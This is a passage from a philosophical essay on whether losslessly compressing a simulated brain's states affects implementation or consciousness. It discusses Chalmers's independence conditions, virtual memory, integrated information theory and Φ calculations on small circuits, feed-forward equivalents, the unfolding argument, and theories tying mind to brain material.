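1. Take any CSA and give each of its possible lists a label. This produces an FSA that goes through the same states.
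2. Take any system that implements this FSA, such as the clock and dial.
3. Collect all the physical states of the system that stand for a list in which component 10 has the value 1. Call this group "neuron 10 firing", and call the rest "neuron 10 silent". Do the same for every other component.
4. At any moment, the system is in exactly one group for each component, and together these groups spell out the list for its current label.
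5. When the system moves to the next label, it enters the groups that spell out the next list. It therefore makes every transition that the CSA requires.

So the clock and dial would implement the row of neurons. "Neuron 10 firing" would be a large set of readings with nothing physical in common, and no part of the clock would correspond specifically to neuron 10. The proof works for a CSA of any size, so implementing a simulated brain would only require a dial with more settings.

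This is the best reason to care about one-to-one correspondence. Anyone who thinks that minds depend on computation and that clocks don't have human minds needs some rule about what makes components independent of one another, and the simplest is to give each component its own region. Chalmers, however, describes the separate regions as a stipulation, admits that there may be alternatives, and claims only that his conditions are sufficient for implementation. The view that each neuron must have its own physical part is therefore stronger than his.

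### The condition applied to the compressed row

In the design that updates the states while they are compressed, the first counter alone determines the state of neuron 1, which fires only if the count is zero. The state of neuron 2 can depend on the first two counters, that of neuron 3 on the first three, and that of neuron 16 on the whole list. The regions that determine the neurons' states therefore overlap, and they shift whenever a new run appears earlier in the row.

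The neurons also can't vary separately in the hardware. If each neuron has its own cell, a programmer can silence neuron 10 by changing one cell. In the compressed list, she has to replace (8, 4, 4) with (8, 1, 1, 2, 4). Changing one counter alone usually produces a list that doesn't describe any state of the row. For example, (8, 4, 4) and (8, 5, 3) are both valid, but changing only the middle count of the first list to 5 gives (8, 5, 4), which adds up to 17 instead of 16. Omitting the last count, which can always be worked out from the others, doesn't solve the problem. Then (8, 4) and (14, 1) are both valid, but (14, 4) would need a row of at least 18 neurons.

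This design therefore fails the strict condition, at least if the components are neurons, but they might be something larger. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers says that the level of organization that matters for a mind must be fine enough to determine behaviour, and that in the brain this is probably the level of neurons or a higher one. Suppose the components are groups of four neurons. A programmer could then compress each group separately and keep its list in its own region, so that the row became (4), (4), (0, 4) and (4). Each group has sixteen possible states, and its next state depends on its current one and on the last neuron of the group to its left. The compressed program implements this four-component CSA under the strict condition, even though no neuron has its own cell.

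Even on the strict view, compression might be harmless as long as no run crosses the boundary between two components. But the condition excludes less as the components get larger. If the whole row is one component, the combinatorial-state automaton is just a finite-state automaton, and the clock and dial count as implementing it.

### Unpacking the states before each update

It is less clear whether a program meets the requirement if it unpacks the row before each update, since each neuron then has its own region for only part of each step. The answer depends on whether the moments when the row is packed count. Every computer goes through brief moments that represent nothing, while the voltages on its chips are changing. If one treats the packed state in the same way, the sixteen cells at one update cause the sixteen cells at the next, and the counters only link them. Chalmers holds that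 replacing such links does not change the causal organization, provided that the same parts still depend on each other in the same way. On this reading, the program meets the requirement throughout. Someone who thinks that the parts have to exist all the time would say that it does so only during updates, and would have to decide whether the simulated person's experience stops in between.

The program could use less memory by unpacking four neurons at a time into the same four cells, instead of unpacking the entire row. The second cell would then stand for neurons 2, 6, 10 and 14 in turn. Each neuron would have a cell to itself while the program updates it, but there would never be sixteen cells at once, and no cell would be reserved for neuron 10. This version fails the strict condition, while the version that unpacks the entire row may pass. The two differ only in the size of a temporary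 workspace, which is an odd thing for someone's experience to depend on.

### Virtual memory

The strict condition has a more serious problem, which Chalmers himself pointed out. Most computers use virtual memory. When a program asks for the contents of an address, the system looks up where they are currently stored, in a memory chip or on a disk, and it can move them whenever it needs the space. So even a simulation that gives every neuron its own record has no fixed physical region for neuron 10. If the condition rules out the compressed program, it also rules out the uncompressed program on an ordinary computer. Current versions of macOS and Windows even compress memory that has been idle for a while, so when memory runs short, a simulation written with a separate cell for each neuron might have some of those cells compressed without the programmer knowing.

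Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, thinks that for most kinds of computational model there is no fact about whether a "memory location" means a physical place or a virtual one. A computer's designer can decide which to mean, and Rescorla considers the indeterminacy harmless. It probably is in computer science, but whether a simulated person is in pain can hardly depend on what an engineer means by "memory". Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, raises the more general worry that cognitive scientists can't explain minds in non-mental terms, as they hope to, using a notion of implementation that depends on people's interests and beliefs.

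Chalmers suggests two repairs. One is a more flexible independence condition, which could, for example, require each neuron to have its own region at every moment but allow that region to change. Virtual memory would usually meet this condition. The run-length program would still fail, because neurons 9 to 12 share a counter at the same moment. Someone who wants to accept ordinary simulations and reject compressed ones should probably defend a condition like this, although the collapse proof gives no reason to prefer it to a looser condition that also excludes clocks.

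### A definition in two stages

The other repair would let the compressed program back in. Chalmers suggests saying that the machine implements some more complex CSA under the strict condition, and that this CSA stands in an appropriate mathematical relation to the original one. With virtual memory, the more complex CSA would include the pointers that record where everything is. He doesn't spell out the relation, but for the compressed row there is a natural candidate:

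decode(step(list)) = step(decode(list))

"Step" is the rule for counts on the left side of the equation and the rule for neurons on the right. The equation means that updating the counts and then decoding them gives the same row as decoding the counts and then updating the neurons.

The rule for counts turns (8, 4, 4) into (8, 5, 3), which decodes to 0000000011111000. Decoding (8, 4, 4) first gives 0000000011110000, which the rule for neurons also turns into 0000000011111000. The equation still holds if neuron 3 is also firing at the start. The counts (2, 1, 5, 4, 4) then become (2, 2, 4, 5, 3), and both orders give 0011000011111000. It also holds when two runs merge. For example, (2, 5, 1, 8) becomes (2, 14), and both orders give a row in which every neuron from the third onwards is firing.

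The compressed program meets the first stage if each counter has its own place in memory. The computer can hold the list (8, 5, 4), which the rule turns into (8, 6, 3), but neither list represents a row of sixteen neurons because each adds up to 17. The equation therefore applies only to lists that add up to 16, and the rule always turns such a list into another that adds up to 16. So the compressed program meets the two-stage definition for every possible state of the row.

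The test accepts far too much, as a device made of a clock and sixteen switches shows. The switches are set to the row's starting state and are never touched again, and each step of the device is one tick of the clock. Decoding the device means reading the switches, counting the ticks so far, and working out what the neurons would be doing after that many steps. After *t* ticks, ticking once more and then decoding gives the row after *t* + 1 steps, and so does decoding first and then applying the rule for neurons. The equation holds for every position of the switches, and the clock and the switches all have their own regions, so the device passes both stages.

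But the decoder, not the device, computes everything the neurons do after the start. The device is also a form of lossless compression, because the starting state and the rule determine everything that happens later (a simulation with inputs would also have to record its inputs). Unlike the system that outgrows the universe, it is small enough to build. For a whole brain, it would need only a clock and enough switches to hold the starting state.

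The relation between the two CSAs therefore has to include a limit on the decoder, such as a cap on how much computation it may do. A run-length decoder only adds up counts, so it could stay within a limit that excludes the clock and switches.

### The 2012 exchange and later proposals

Chalmers wrote his paper on the foundations of cognitive science in 1993, and the *Journal of Cognitive Science* published it in 2012 with commentaries and a reply. Sprevak objected that Chalmers's account of implementation is not general enough, leaves important relations unclear, and fails to block arguments like Putnam's. The parts he criticized included the requirement of separate regions.

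Brown (2012) argues in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* that CSAs are too powerful. Each component's next value can depend in any way on the entire current state, so a CSA can perform any computation in a single step. One could write a CSA that takes the row straight from 0000000011110000 to 0000000011111111 without showing activity spreading from neuron to neuron. Brown also suggests that finite CSAs without input have trivial implementations much like those Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. A simulated brain in a simulated world would be such a CSA if the simulation received no outside input. If Brown is right, giving each neuron its own region would not be enough to exclude these trivial implementations.

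In his reply, Chalmers endorsed a different formalism, the abstract state machine, which the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich developed to describe algorithms at the level of detail their designers use. A state is a collection of objects with functions defined on them, and a program is a set of rules for changing the functions' values. One function could describe the row by giving each neuron a 0 or a 1, and another could describe it by giving each run a length. Abstract state machines capture the difference between the two algorithms better than a CSA does, but they don't settle whether a computer that runs the second algorithm also runs the first. That still depends on what one requires of the hardware and the decoder.

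Matthias Scheutz, who also took part in the exchange, had argued in 2001 that the most important restriction concerns which physical states one may group together. Shagrir reports this argument in *Computation, implementation, cognition* and describes a circuit that shows why having separate regions doesn't determine how to group the states. The circuit has two inputs. If both are above 5 volts, the output is above 5 volts. If both are below 2.5 volts, the output is below 2.5 volts. Otherwise the output is between 2.5 and 5 volts. If "1" means more than 5 volts, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, but if "1" means more than 2.5 volts, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

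Suppose someone built the toy row from these circuits, one for each neuron, with high voltages in the cells for neurons 9 to 12 and low voltages elsewhere. At first, the row is 0000000011110000 under both the lower and the higher threshold. After one step, the cells for neurons 9 and 13 are at a middle voltage, so the row is 0000000011111000 under the lower threshold and 0000000001110000 under the higher one. After four steps, neurons 9 to 16 are all firing under the lower threshold, and the whole row is silent under the higher one. The same hardware implements two different networks, even though every neuron has its own physical part throughout. Shagrir argues that if computation is enough for a mind, a system of this kind could have two minds at once, and he thinks this makes it less plausible that computation is enough. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have more than one mind.

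In *The Swapping Constraint*, Henry Ian Schiller addresses the grouping problem by counting two physical states as the same computational state only if swapping them would not change how the system goes on. His target is an example by Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which someone drops coins into a bucket of water and a device translates the ripples into the outputs of a vending machine. Each coin leaves the water in a new state, and the translation makes these states count as those of a working machine. The ripples would fail Schiller's test. The compressed row should pass it, because each state of the row has exactly one list, and two copies of the list differ physically only by tiny variations in charge that do not affect the computation. The clock and switches probably fail, because four ticks from 0000000011110000 and three ticks from 0000000011111000 stand for the same row, but swapping these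 two states would change the later states of the device. If that is right, Schiller's test excludes clocks without requiring a separate part for each neuron.

*Implementing artificial consciousness* (Dung and Kersten, 2024) discusses a stricter proposal by the philosopher Derek Shiller. He suggests that a system's functional parts must correspond fairly directly to its physical parts, act through their own causal powers, and remain the same parts over time independently of the roles they play. Run-length encoding makes the correspondence less direct, and the neurons each entry represents keep changing. But Shiller thinks that conventional computers violate all three requirements, so on his view an uncompressed simulation on such a computer would fail them too.

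One of his arguments is also the best positive case for separate parts. Functionalists say that a system has a mind because its parts interact in certain ways, which suggests that the parts must exist before they can interact. In the compressed row, no part corresponds to neuron 10. A defender of compression can answer that the counters also exist and interact, and that the dependencies among them preserve those among the neurons. Who is right depends on whether the interacting parts must match the neurons one for one, which functionalism in general does not settle.

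Dung and Kersten present Shiller with a dilemma. If his requirements apply to computation in general, then laptops don't compute, which is absurd. If they apply only to consciousness, intuitions about what counts as implementing a computation can't support them. They prefer the mechanistic account, which many philosophers have adopted, according to Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation*. On this account, roughly, a physical system computes if its function is to manipulate states according to a rule. A machine that updates run lengths clearly qualifies, although this alone doesn't show that it also carries out the computation defined over neurons.

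The same dilemma applies to the strict demand for separate regions. If the demand covers all computation, it implies that a laptop with virtual memory isn't really running its programs. If it covers only minds, its defenders need a reason to think that experience depends on where the parts of a computation are, and the collapse proof doesn't give one. The proof shows that components need some kind of independence, but a much weaker condition than separate regions might provide it.

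## The view that only the computer's own causal structure counts

Anyone who insists on a separate part for every neuron needs a reason to think that experience depends on the hardware. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, provides one. According to IIT, an experience is a structure of physical causes and effects, so a machine has experiences like ours only if its own components act on one another much as our neurons do, whatever its program represents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the theory requires physical and not merely functional integration.

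According to IIT, a simulated brain that runs as a program on an ordinary computer doesn't have the brain's experience whether or not its states are compressed, so compression can't take it away. But if engineers build a circuit around a particular encoding, IIT implies that the choice of encoding can determine whether the circuit is conscious at all.

### From experience to Φ

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from five properties that they think every experience has, and ask what a physical system would need in order to account for them. Most theories of consciousness instead start from the brain and ask how it could produce experience, a question that Tononi and Koch suspect has no answer. The five properties are that an experience exists for whoever has it, has structure, differs from other possible experiences, is unified, and has definite limits. As an example of unity,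 they note that seeing the word "HONEYMOON" is more than seeing "HONEY" on the left and "MOON" on the right. The current version of the theory, IIT 4.0, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published in 2023, words the list a little differently but uses it in the same way.

The theory then turns each property of experience into a requirement on physical systems. According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), it defines "physical" in terms of cause–effect power, which is the ability to affect something and to be affected by something. Since an experience exists for its owner and not for an observer, the system must have this power over itself. Since an experience is unified, the system as a whole must have some power that its parts would lack if they worked separately.

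Φ (phi) measures this last requirement. Roughly, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take a set of elements in its present state and work out what that state implies about the set's own previous and next states.
2. Cut the set in two by replacing the signals that cross from one part to the other with random noise, and see how much the answer to step 1 changes.
3. Try every possible cut. Φ is the change that the least damaging cut makes.
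4. Do the same for every other set of elements. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi calls it a complex.

A cut only needs to block signals in one direction. If some part of the system sends signals to the rest but never receives any back, blocking the return path changes nothing, so Φ is zero. Every purely feed-forward system, in which signals never return to where they came from, is therefore unconscious. Two people in conversation form a system with a Φ above zero, but each of their brains has a much higher Φ, so by step 4 there are two experiences and no third one for the pair.

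Φ measures the amount of consciousness, and the full pattern of causes and effects within the complex gives that consciousness its character. On Tononi's account, this character includes the way space seems to extend around us.

Tononi and Koch's best evidence comes from human brains. The cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it do not report any loss of consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently. The theory also inspired a test in which a magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex and electrodes record the response. In people who are awake, the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes stereotyped. The test scores the response by how well it compresses, and a highly compressible response indicates unconsciousness.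 The score describes the brain's activity, and it doesn't imply that storing a varied response in fewer bits would make anyone less conscious.

### Why the program drops out

Tononi and Koch deny that a computer simulating a human brain down to its synapses would have the brain's consciousness, because the simulated neurons have no causal power of their own. They compare this to simulating a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. Functionalists can reply that experience might be more like arithmetic than gravity, since a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add. The comparison therefore illustrates the theory but doesn't support it. The theory excludes the simulated neurons because it requires a conscious system to have physical power over itself.

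The computer is a physical system and might itself be conscious. To find out, one would have to look for the sets of its physical components, such as transistors, that have the highest Φ. Tononi and Koch suspect that a conventional computer would break up into many tiny complexes, each with a low Φ, because a logic gate typically takes signals from only a few other gates and passes its output to only a few, whereas a cortical neuron is connected to thousands of others. These complexes would also change at the speed of the computer's clock, on a timescale far shorter than the tenth of a second or so that they consider relevant to human experience.

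In an endnote, they apply the point to an extreme case, a Turing machine, which can run any program with a single head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It could simulate a brain very slowly, and all its causal power would lie in the head, which follows one of a few simple instructions at each step.

Nobody can check these expectations for a real computer, because the number of states, subsets and cuts grows exponentially with the number of elements. A typical worked example has three to six elements (Albantakis 2025, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*). In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall, Tononi, Koch and colleagues (2024) therefore analysed a small network of on–off elements and a basic stored-program computer that they designed to simulate it exactly. The computer was made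 of the same kind of elements as the network.

Findlay and colleagues looked for the network's causal structure in the whole computer, in subsets of its elements, and in larger units formed by grouping elements, and did not find it in any of them. When they analyzed the computer element by element, it divided into many small complexes with negligible Φ. They attribute this to the standard design of computers, in which a processor handles the simulated elements one at a time, so elements that act on each other directly in the original network take turns using the same hardware in the simulation. They also show that the result does not depend on what the simulated network does. They conclude that a computer could possibly simulate the neurons of our brains without having our experience.

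This would apply to a compressed brain as well. The computer's gates keep the same wiring whether its program updates (8, 4, 4) or sixteen separate cells. Unpacking the states first, reusing old results or sharing storage between two brains does not rewire them either. The bits in memory would differ, so some of the tiny complexes would be in different states, and if IIT is right their tiny experiences might differ too. But none of these would be the simulated person's experience. Moravec thinks that compression is harmless because the simulated mind exists however the computer stores it. A supporter of IIT can agree that compression does the simulated person no harm, but because they think the simulation does not create a person at all.

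### Two ways to count to four

IIT allows for conscious machines. Tononi and Koch see no reason why neuromorphic hardware, with physical components in place of individual neurons, could not one day approach our level of consciousness. Changing the encoding on such hardware means changing the wiring, which under IIT can make a large difference to consciousness, even in a tiny circuit.

Suppose that a circuit has two elements, each either 0 or 1, and that it counts from zero to three and then starts again. In ordinary binary it goes through the states

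00, 01, 10, 11, and back to 00.

Call the left-hand digit the high bit and the right-hand digit the low bit. The low bit changes at every step. The high bit changes only when the low bit is 1. So the update rules are:

new low = NOT low

new high = high XOR low

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The high bit depends on the low bit, but not vice versa. From state 01, the circuit goes to 10. If we block the path from the high bit to the low bit and feed in noise instead, the next state is still certain to be 10, because the noise doesn't affect the low bit. Blocking the path makes no difference in any other state either, so the Φ of the pair is zero.

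Engineers often use another order, called a Gray code, in which only one bit changes at a time:

00, 01, 11, 10, and back to 00.

In these four states, the next value of the high bit is 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is always the present value of the low bit. The next value of the low bit is 1, 1, 0 and 0, which is always the opposite of the present high bit. The rules are therefore:

new high = low

new low = NOT high

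Now each bit depends entirely on the other. The intact circuit always goes from 01 to 11. If noise replaces the signal from the low bit to the high bit, the circuit is equally likely to go from 01 to 01 or 11. If noise replaces the signal in the other direction, it is equally likely to go to 10 or 11. Either cut changes the probabilities of the next state, so Φ is above zero, and IIT implies that this pair of elements has a minimal experience. Tononi and Koch accept such consequences. They think a photodiode connected to a one-bit memory would have a trace of experience.

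Both circuits use two bits and count to four, and translating between them takes a single XOR gate, since the low bit in ordinary binary is the XOR of the two bits in the Gray code. A limit on how much work a decoder may do could exclude Chalmers's clocks, but it would easily allow this translation. The encoding matters here because it is built into the circuit's wiring. If a programmer stored the count in one code or the other on an ordinary computer, the processor's wiring would be the same and there would be no important difference under IIT.

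### Circuits that do the same thing without feedback

Hanson and Walker (2020) give a larger example in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*. A tollbooth has to lift its barrier after receiving eight quarters, so its circuit needs eight states. Hanson and Walker designed two versions, each with three one-bit memory devices. In the first, they assigned the three-bit labels at random, so the circuit went from 000 to 110, then to 010, 101 and so on. Its memory devices depended on one another, and standard software for calculating Φ gave a value above zero in every state. The second version used ordinary binary counting with the low bit written first. It had no feedback between its devices, and its Φ was zero in every state. If IIT is right, the first tollbooth is slightly conscious and the second is not, although they behave identically.

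*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker 2019) shows that a replacement like this is always possible, because every system with a Φ above zero has a functional equivalent with a Φ of zero. A philosophical zombie is a system that behaves just like a conscious one but feels nothing. The proof relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a result from the 1960s, which implies that components without feedback between them can reproduce any finite automaton. The equivalent may need more states, however, so a defender of IIT could say that Φ measures how efficiently a system does its work.

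To exclude that reply, Hanson and Walker looked for feed-forward versions of the same size, whose states match the original's one for one. These exist if the states can be split repeatedly into equal groups, so that all members of a group lead to the same next group. In the count to four, 0 and 2 both lead to odd numbers, and 1 and 3 both lead to even ones. The low bit in ordinary binary records only whether the number is odd, so its current value determines its next one. In the Gray code, the high bit separates 0 and 1 from 2 and 3. But 0 leads to 1, in the same group, while 1 leads to 2, in the other group, so the high bit's current value doesn't determine its next one.

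In one of Hanson and Walker's examples, a network of one XOR gate and two XNOR gates, which give the opposite output to an XOR gate, has plenty of feedback and a positive Φ. Its feed-forward double has a NOT gate that flips its own value, a second gate that copies its own value, and a third that copies the second. Not every network has a feed-forward double of the same size. For example, some eight-state computations can't fit into three bits without feedback. Hanson and Walker know of no general way to tell in advance which networks have one, though symmetry in how the states follow one another is necessary.

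This last point matters for the sixteen-neuron row. Suppose that a chip had one element for each of its neurons. Each element would depend only on itself and its left neighbour, so nothing would ever flow from right to left, and the row's Φ would be zero before anyone compressed it. Now take the moment when the state is (8, 5, 3) and look only at the last run, which consists of three silent neurons. In separate cells those neurons go from 000 to 100, 110 and 111. A run-length chip would instead count how many of them are still silent, from 3 down to 0, and then stop. In two bits that is 11, 10, 01, 00, and the rules are:

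new high = high AND low

new low = high AND NOT low

Each bit now depends on the other. Relabelling doesn't remove this dependence, because none of the three ways of dividing 3, 2, 1 and 0 into pairs passes the test. If we pair 3 with 2, for example, 3 leads to a number in its own pair and 2 does not. Compression has saved one bit but introduced feedback. Φ is always zero without feedback and may be above zero with it, so we can't assume that compressing a circuit lowers its Φ.

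A chip modelled on the cortex would probably be different. The cortex is full of feedback, so a chip with one element per neuron and matching connections might have a high Φ. Compression would replace many interacting elements with a few counters. The chip would also need shared machinery to track which neurons each counter stood for, much like the processor that, according to Findlay and colleagues, gives a computer its low Φ.

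On IIT, merging silent neurons could change the chip's experience even though none of them was firing. Tononi and Koch think that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired, because its silence makes some past and future states of the brain less likely. If a drug made the same neuron unable to fire, its activity would not change, but it would stop contributing. A chip that counts a million silent neurons with one counter no longer has a million elements that could each have fired. Nobody can calculate Φ for a chip of that size, so the change in experience is only an expectation.

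### Is the difference between the circuits real?

Hanson and Walker conclude that Φ depends on arbitrary labels. The two tollbooths go through matching states in the same order, and Hanson and Walker think only the names of the states differ. They propose that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to two systems whose states follow one another in the same pattern.

Defenders of IIT can answer that the labels describe real differences in wiring. Someone with a probe could tell the two four-state counters apart by holding the high bit at 1. In the ordinary binary circuit, the low bit would keep switching between 0 and 1, while in the Gray-code circuit it would stay at 0. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a similar case with three networks of three elements each. All three step through eight states when they receive an input and give an output in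 one particular state. But their elements interact differently, so under IIT they have different causal structures, and one of them splits into two smaller complexes with low Φ. Supporters of the theory would expect this result, since they think consciousness depends on a system's causal structure rather than on what the system does.

Hanson and Walker's proposal also has a problem that they do not discuss in their papers. They evaluate systems as finite-state automata, which Chalmers gave up on as descriptions of minds because clocks implement them too easily. A simulated brain that receives no input has a finite number of states, so it must eventually enter a repeating cycle. A machine with only the states in that cycle would match a clock with the same number of positions, so the proposed rule would give both the same score.

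In their 2020 paper, they avoid this problem by asking what evidence could show that the two tollbooths' different wiring gives rise to different experiences. If scientists judge by behaviour, the tollbooths are equally conscious and IIT is wrong about at least one of them. Judging by the wiring instead would mean using Φ to test Φ, so no result could count against the theory.

### The unfolding argument

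Hanson and Walker's tollbooths are a concrete version of the unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019. Doerig and colleagues direct it against every theory that ties consciousness to a particular causal structure regardless of what the structure does. It goes as follows:

1. Scientists find out what people experience from what they say and do.
2. For every network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
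3. According to IIT, the network with feedback may be conscious, but the feed-forward network can't be.
4. So IIT predicts a difference in experience where every experiment on behaviour would give identical results.

If behaviour is a reliable guide to experience, IIT is false. If it isn't, experiments that depend on people's reports can't support IIT.

The second premise holds if the behaviour lasts for a limited time, and Tononi and Koch accept it. One can replace a network with a stack of copies, one for each moment, each passing signals only to the next. Unfolding one second of activity in 86 billion neurons, with a step every millisecond, would take 86 trillion elements. But the argument requires only that unfolding be possible, and Hanson and Walker's tollbooths show that it sometimes takes no extra elements.

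In *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel extended the argument to cases that don't involve feedback. The same difficulty arises for any theory if replacing one system with another could change what the theory predicts about experience without changing the reports. Lossless compression of a brain-like chip would be such a replacement. The compressed chip would describe its toothache in the same words as the original, and if the two had different values of Φ, no experiment on their behaviour could show whether the difference mattered.

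Albantakis replies that the argument leaves out the evidence the whole field depends on. Each of us knows firsthand that we have experiences and that our reports usually match them. That gives us reason to trust the reports of healthy adults, whose brains are like our own. We have no such reason to trust an unfolded copy, so its reports do not count against the theory. She adds that Marius Usher, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and others have challenged the argument's premises on practical and philosophical grounds.

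Tononi and Koch had already argued that scientists should test such a theory on people whose experiences they are confident about, then extend it to infants, animals and machines. Physicists similarly inferred from general relativity that black holes should exist, long before anyone observed one. IIT makes unusual predictions about people. According to Albantakis, it implies that changing the connections within the main complex should alter experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same, and that silent neurons may contribute to experience, which researchers are now testing.

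This reply is convincing about human brains, because it shows that IIT can fail a test, which the unfolding argument seemed to rule out. It is much less convincing about simulated brains. Suppose a rival theory used the same mathematics but allowed Φ to come from simulated neurons as well as physical ones. The neurons in a living brain are physical, so the two theories would make the same predictions in every experiment on people. Their predictions would differ only for simulations, whose reports would be the same whichever theory was true. The evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and the cerebellum therefore supports both theories equally. The reason to prefer IIT would have to be its claim that only physical causal power is real enough to constitute an experience, which no experiment on people tests.

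### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still dispute IIT. In 2023 a large group of them called it pseudoscience, and a commentary in *Nature Neuroscience* repeated the charge in 2025, though a survey found that only a small minority of the field fully agreed. In April 2025 *Nature* published a large experiment that tested IIT against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, using predictions that supporters of both had approved in advance. In the initial results, two of IIT's three predictions had met the agreed standard, and none of its rival's had. All the predictions concerned human brains, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a simulation would be conscious.

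Some researchers want to keep part of the theory. Anil Seth, a co-author of Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues' *Integrated information theory* (2026), agrees that conscious experiences are informative and integrated, but is less happy with the claim that integrated information *is* consciousness. Someone with this more modest view could use Φ as a sign of consciousness in brains and remain undecided about computers. Only the stronger claim excludes simulated minds and, as *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out, it implies that functionalism is false of consciousness.

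Functionalists have begun to respond to Findlay and colleagues in similar mathematical detail. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes a way to reduce a system to what matters for its function. Two internal states count as the same if the system would respond identically to every sequence of inputs, whichever of the two it started in. Merging all such states gives what the paper calls the system's canonical structure, which is the same for any two systems with the same complete input–output behaviour. On a version of functionalism that requires only that this structure match, the two tollbooths are equivalent, a network is equivalent to its unfolded copy, and a compressed brain is equivalent to an uncompressed one.

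However, the canonical structure can leave out most of what happens inside a system. Suppose the only output of the toy row is the state of neuron 16. How soon that neuron fires depends only on which firing neuron is furthest to the right. The states 0000000011110000 and 0000000000010000 would therefore count as the same, because in both the rightmost firing neuron is neuron 12 and neuron 16 fires after four steps. Of the row's 65,536 states, only 17 would remain, one for each possible position of the rightmost firing neuron and one for a silent row. Run-length encoding preserves every difference between the neurons, but this definition discards any difference that never affects behaviour. It also treats a giant lookup table as equivalent to a brain with the same behaviour, which is close to the behaviourism that Chalmers wanted to avoid. The functionalism named in the paper's title is more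 demanding. It requires a system to have its functional organization intrinsically, and it takes into account how the system's internal causes respond to interventions. Such interventions would also distinguish the two four-state counters.

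## Theories that tie mind to the fine physical detail of brains

IIT gives one reason to care about hardware, which is that a conscious system has to have physical power over itself. Other theories point to the chemistry of living cells, or to the electromagnetic field around the brain. It is easy to run these theories together, because they all hold that a program leaves out some physical detail that a mind needs. But they disagree about which detail it is, and compression could remove only some of the candidates. There are at least three separate claims:

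- *The material claim:* a mind needs brain tissue, or some other material with the same causal powers.
- *The fine-detail claim:* a mind depends on causes and effects finer than the firing of neurons.
- *The one-to-one claim:* a mind needs a separate physical process for each neural process.

### The material claim

In 1980 John Searle argued that no program is enough for a mind, however well it imitates a brain. He thought a machine with a mind would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, though he did not assume that only neurons could have them. In one of his examples, a man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes go through the same pattern of activity as the brain does when it answers a question in Chinese. Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, even though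 each synapse had its own physical counterpart.

Brinz (2026) notes in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* that Searle did not explain how to tell which causal powers matter. They can't all matter, because a machine with every causal power of a Chinese speaker's brain would also have that person's memories and emotions, which aren't necessary for understanding Chinese.

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, gives a reason to think the material matters, at least for cognition. She calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description accounts for everything we have seen it do, and if people could feasibly build a system that fits the description from a fundamentally different material. Digital computers meet this standard because engineers designed them so that their materials have almost no effect on what they compute. Chirimuuta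 thinks evolution could not use such a design, because brains had to run on little energy. A human brain uses about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses about two million. She illustrates the alternative with a forearm used for signalling. An arm with only two meaningful positions can send one bit. It can send far more if every angle counts, but the code then depends on how arms move and would be hard to transfer to a candle or a shoe. She likewise expects brains to save energy by exploiting as many physical properties of their cells as they can.

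Zoe Drayson objects that computation is independent of its medium by definition, so any computation in the brain must be too. Chirimuuta replies that nobody has shown that the brain carries out a formal computation. Neuroscientists' models are abstract because they leave out details, which doesn't imply that the brain works by implementing them. Her argument concerns what brains can do and what resources other materials would need to do the same, so it does not show that a simulation using vastly more resources would feel nothing.

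If a mind depends on the brain's material, a simulation on ordinary chips already lacks something a mind needs, so compression can't remove it. A programmer can replace sixteen cells with three counters because a digital computation doesn't depend on its physical medium. Chirimuuta thinks brains lack this independence.

### The fine-detail claim

Functionalists can accept the fine-detail claim by holding that a mind depends on what the parts of a brain do, and that some of the important parts are much smaller than neurons. Peter Godfrey-Smith defends a view of this kind. Chalmers uses "perfect" simulations, which reproduce every process that affects how the brain works, to argue that minds do not depend on their material. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith objects to this use of them.

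The best evidence for the claim comes from chemistry. A spike usually causes a neuron to release neurotransmitters, and their effect on the next cell depends on the shapes of particular molecules. Chirimuuta draws on work by Rosa Cao, who describes the range of chemical sensors on each neuron and how glial cells contribute to signalling even though they are not electrically excitable. Simulated networks of spiking neurons leave out nearly all of this, and they learn at very different rates from animals. However, Chirimuuta acknowledges a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of the cortex performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

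Chemistry is also a problem for the thought experiment in which chips replace neurons one by one. Brinz quotes Chirimuuta's view, from a 2024 book, that a perfect substitute for a neuron would have to be more like a duplicate neuron than the electronics Chalmers imagines. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, a post on an online forum, argues that the chip would have to detect every kind of neurotransmitter at every point on its surface and make new ones to send out, probably by recycling the chemicals that arrived. Once the chip carried out these reactions, it would no longer need to simulate them, and it would be turning into a neuron. Compressing a simulated brain region by region avoids this problem because the regions only exchange numbers, but these critics doubt that the simulation was conscious to begin with.

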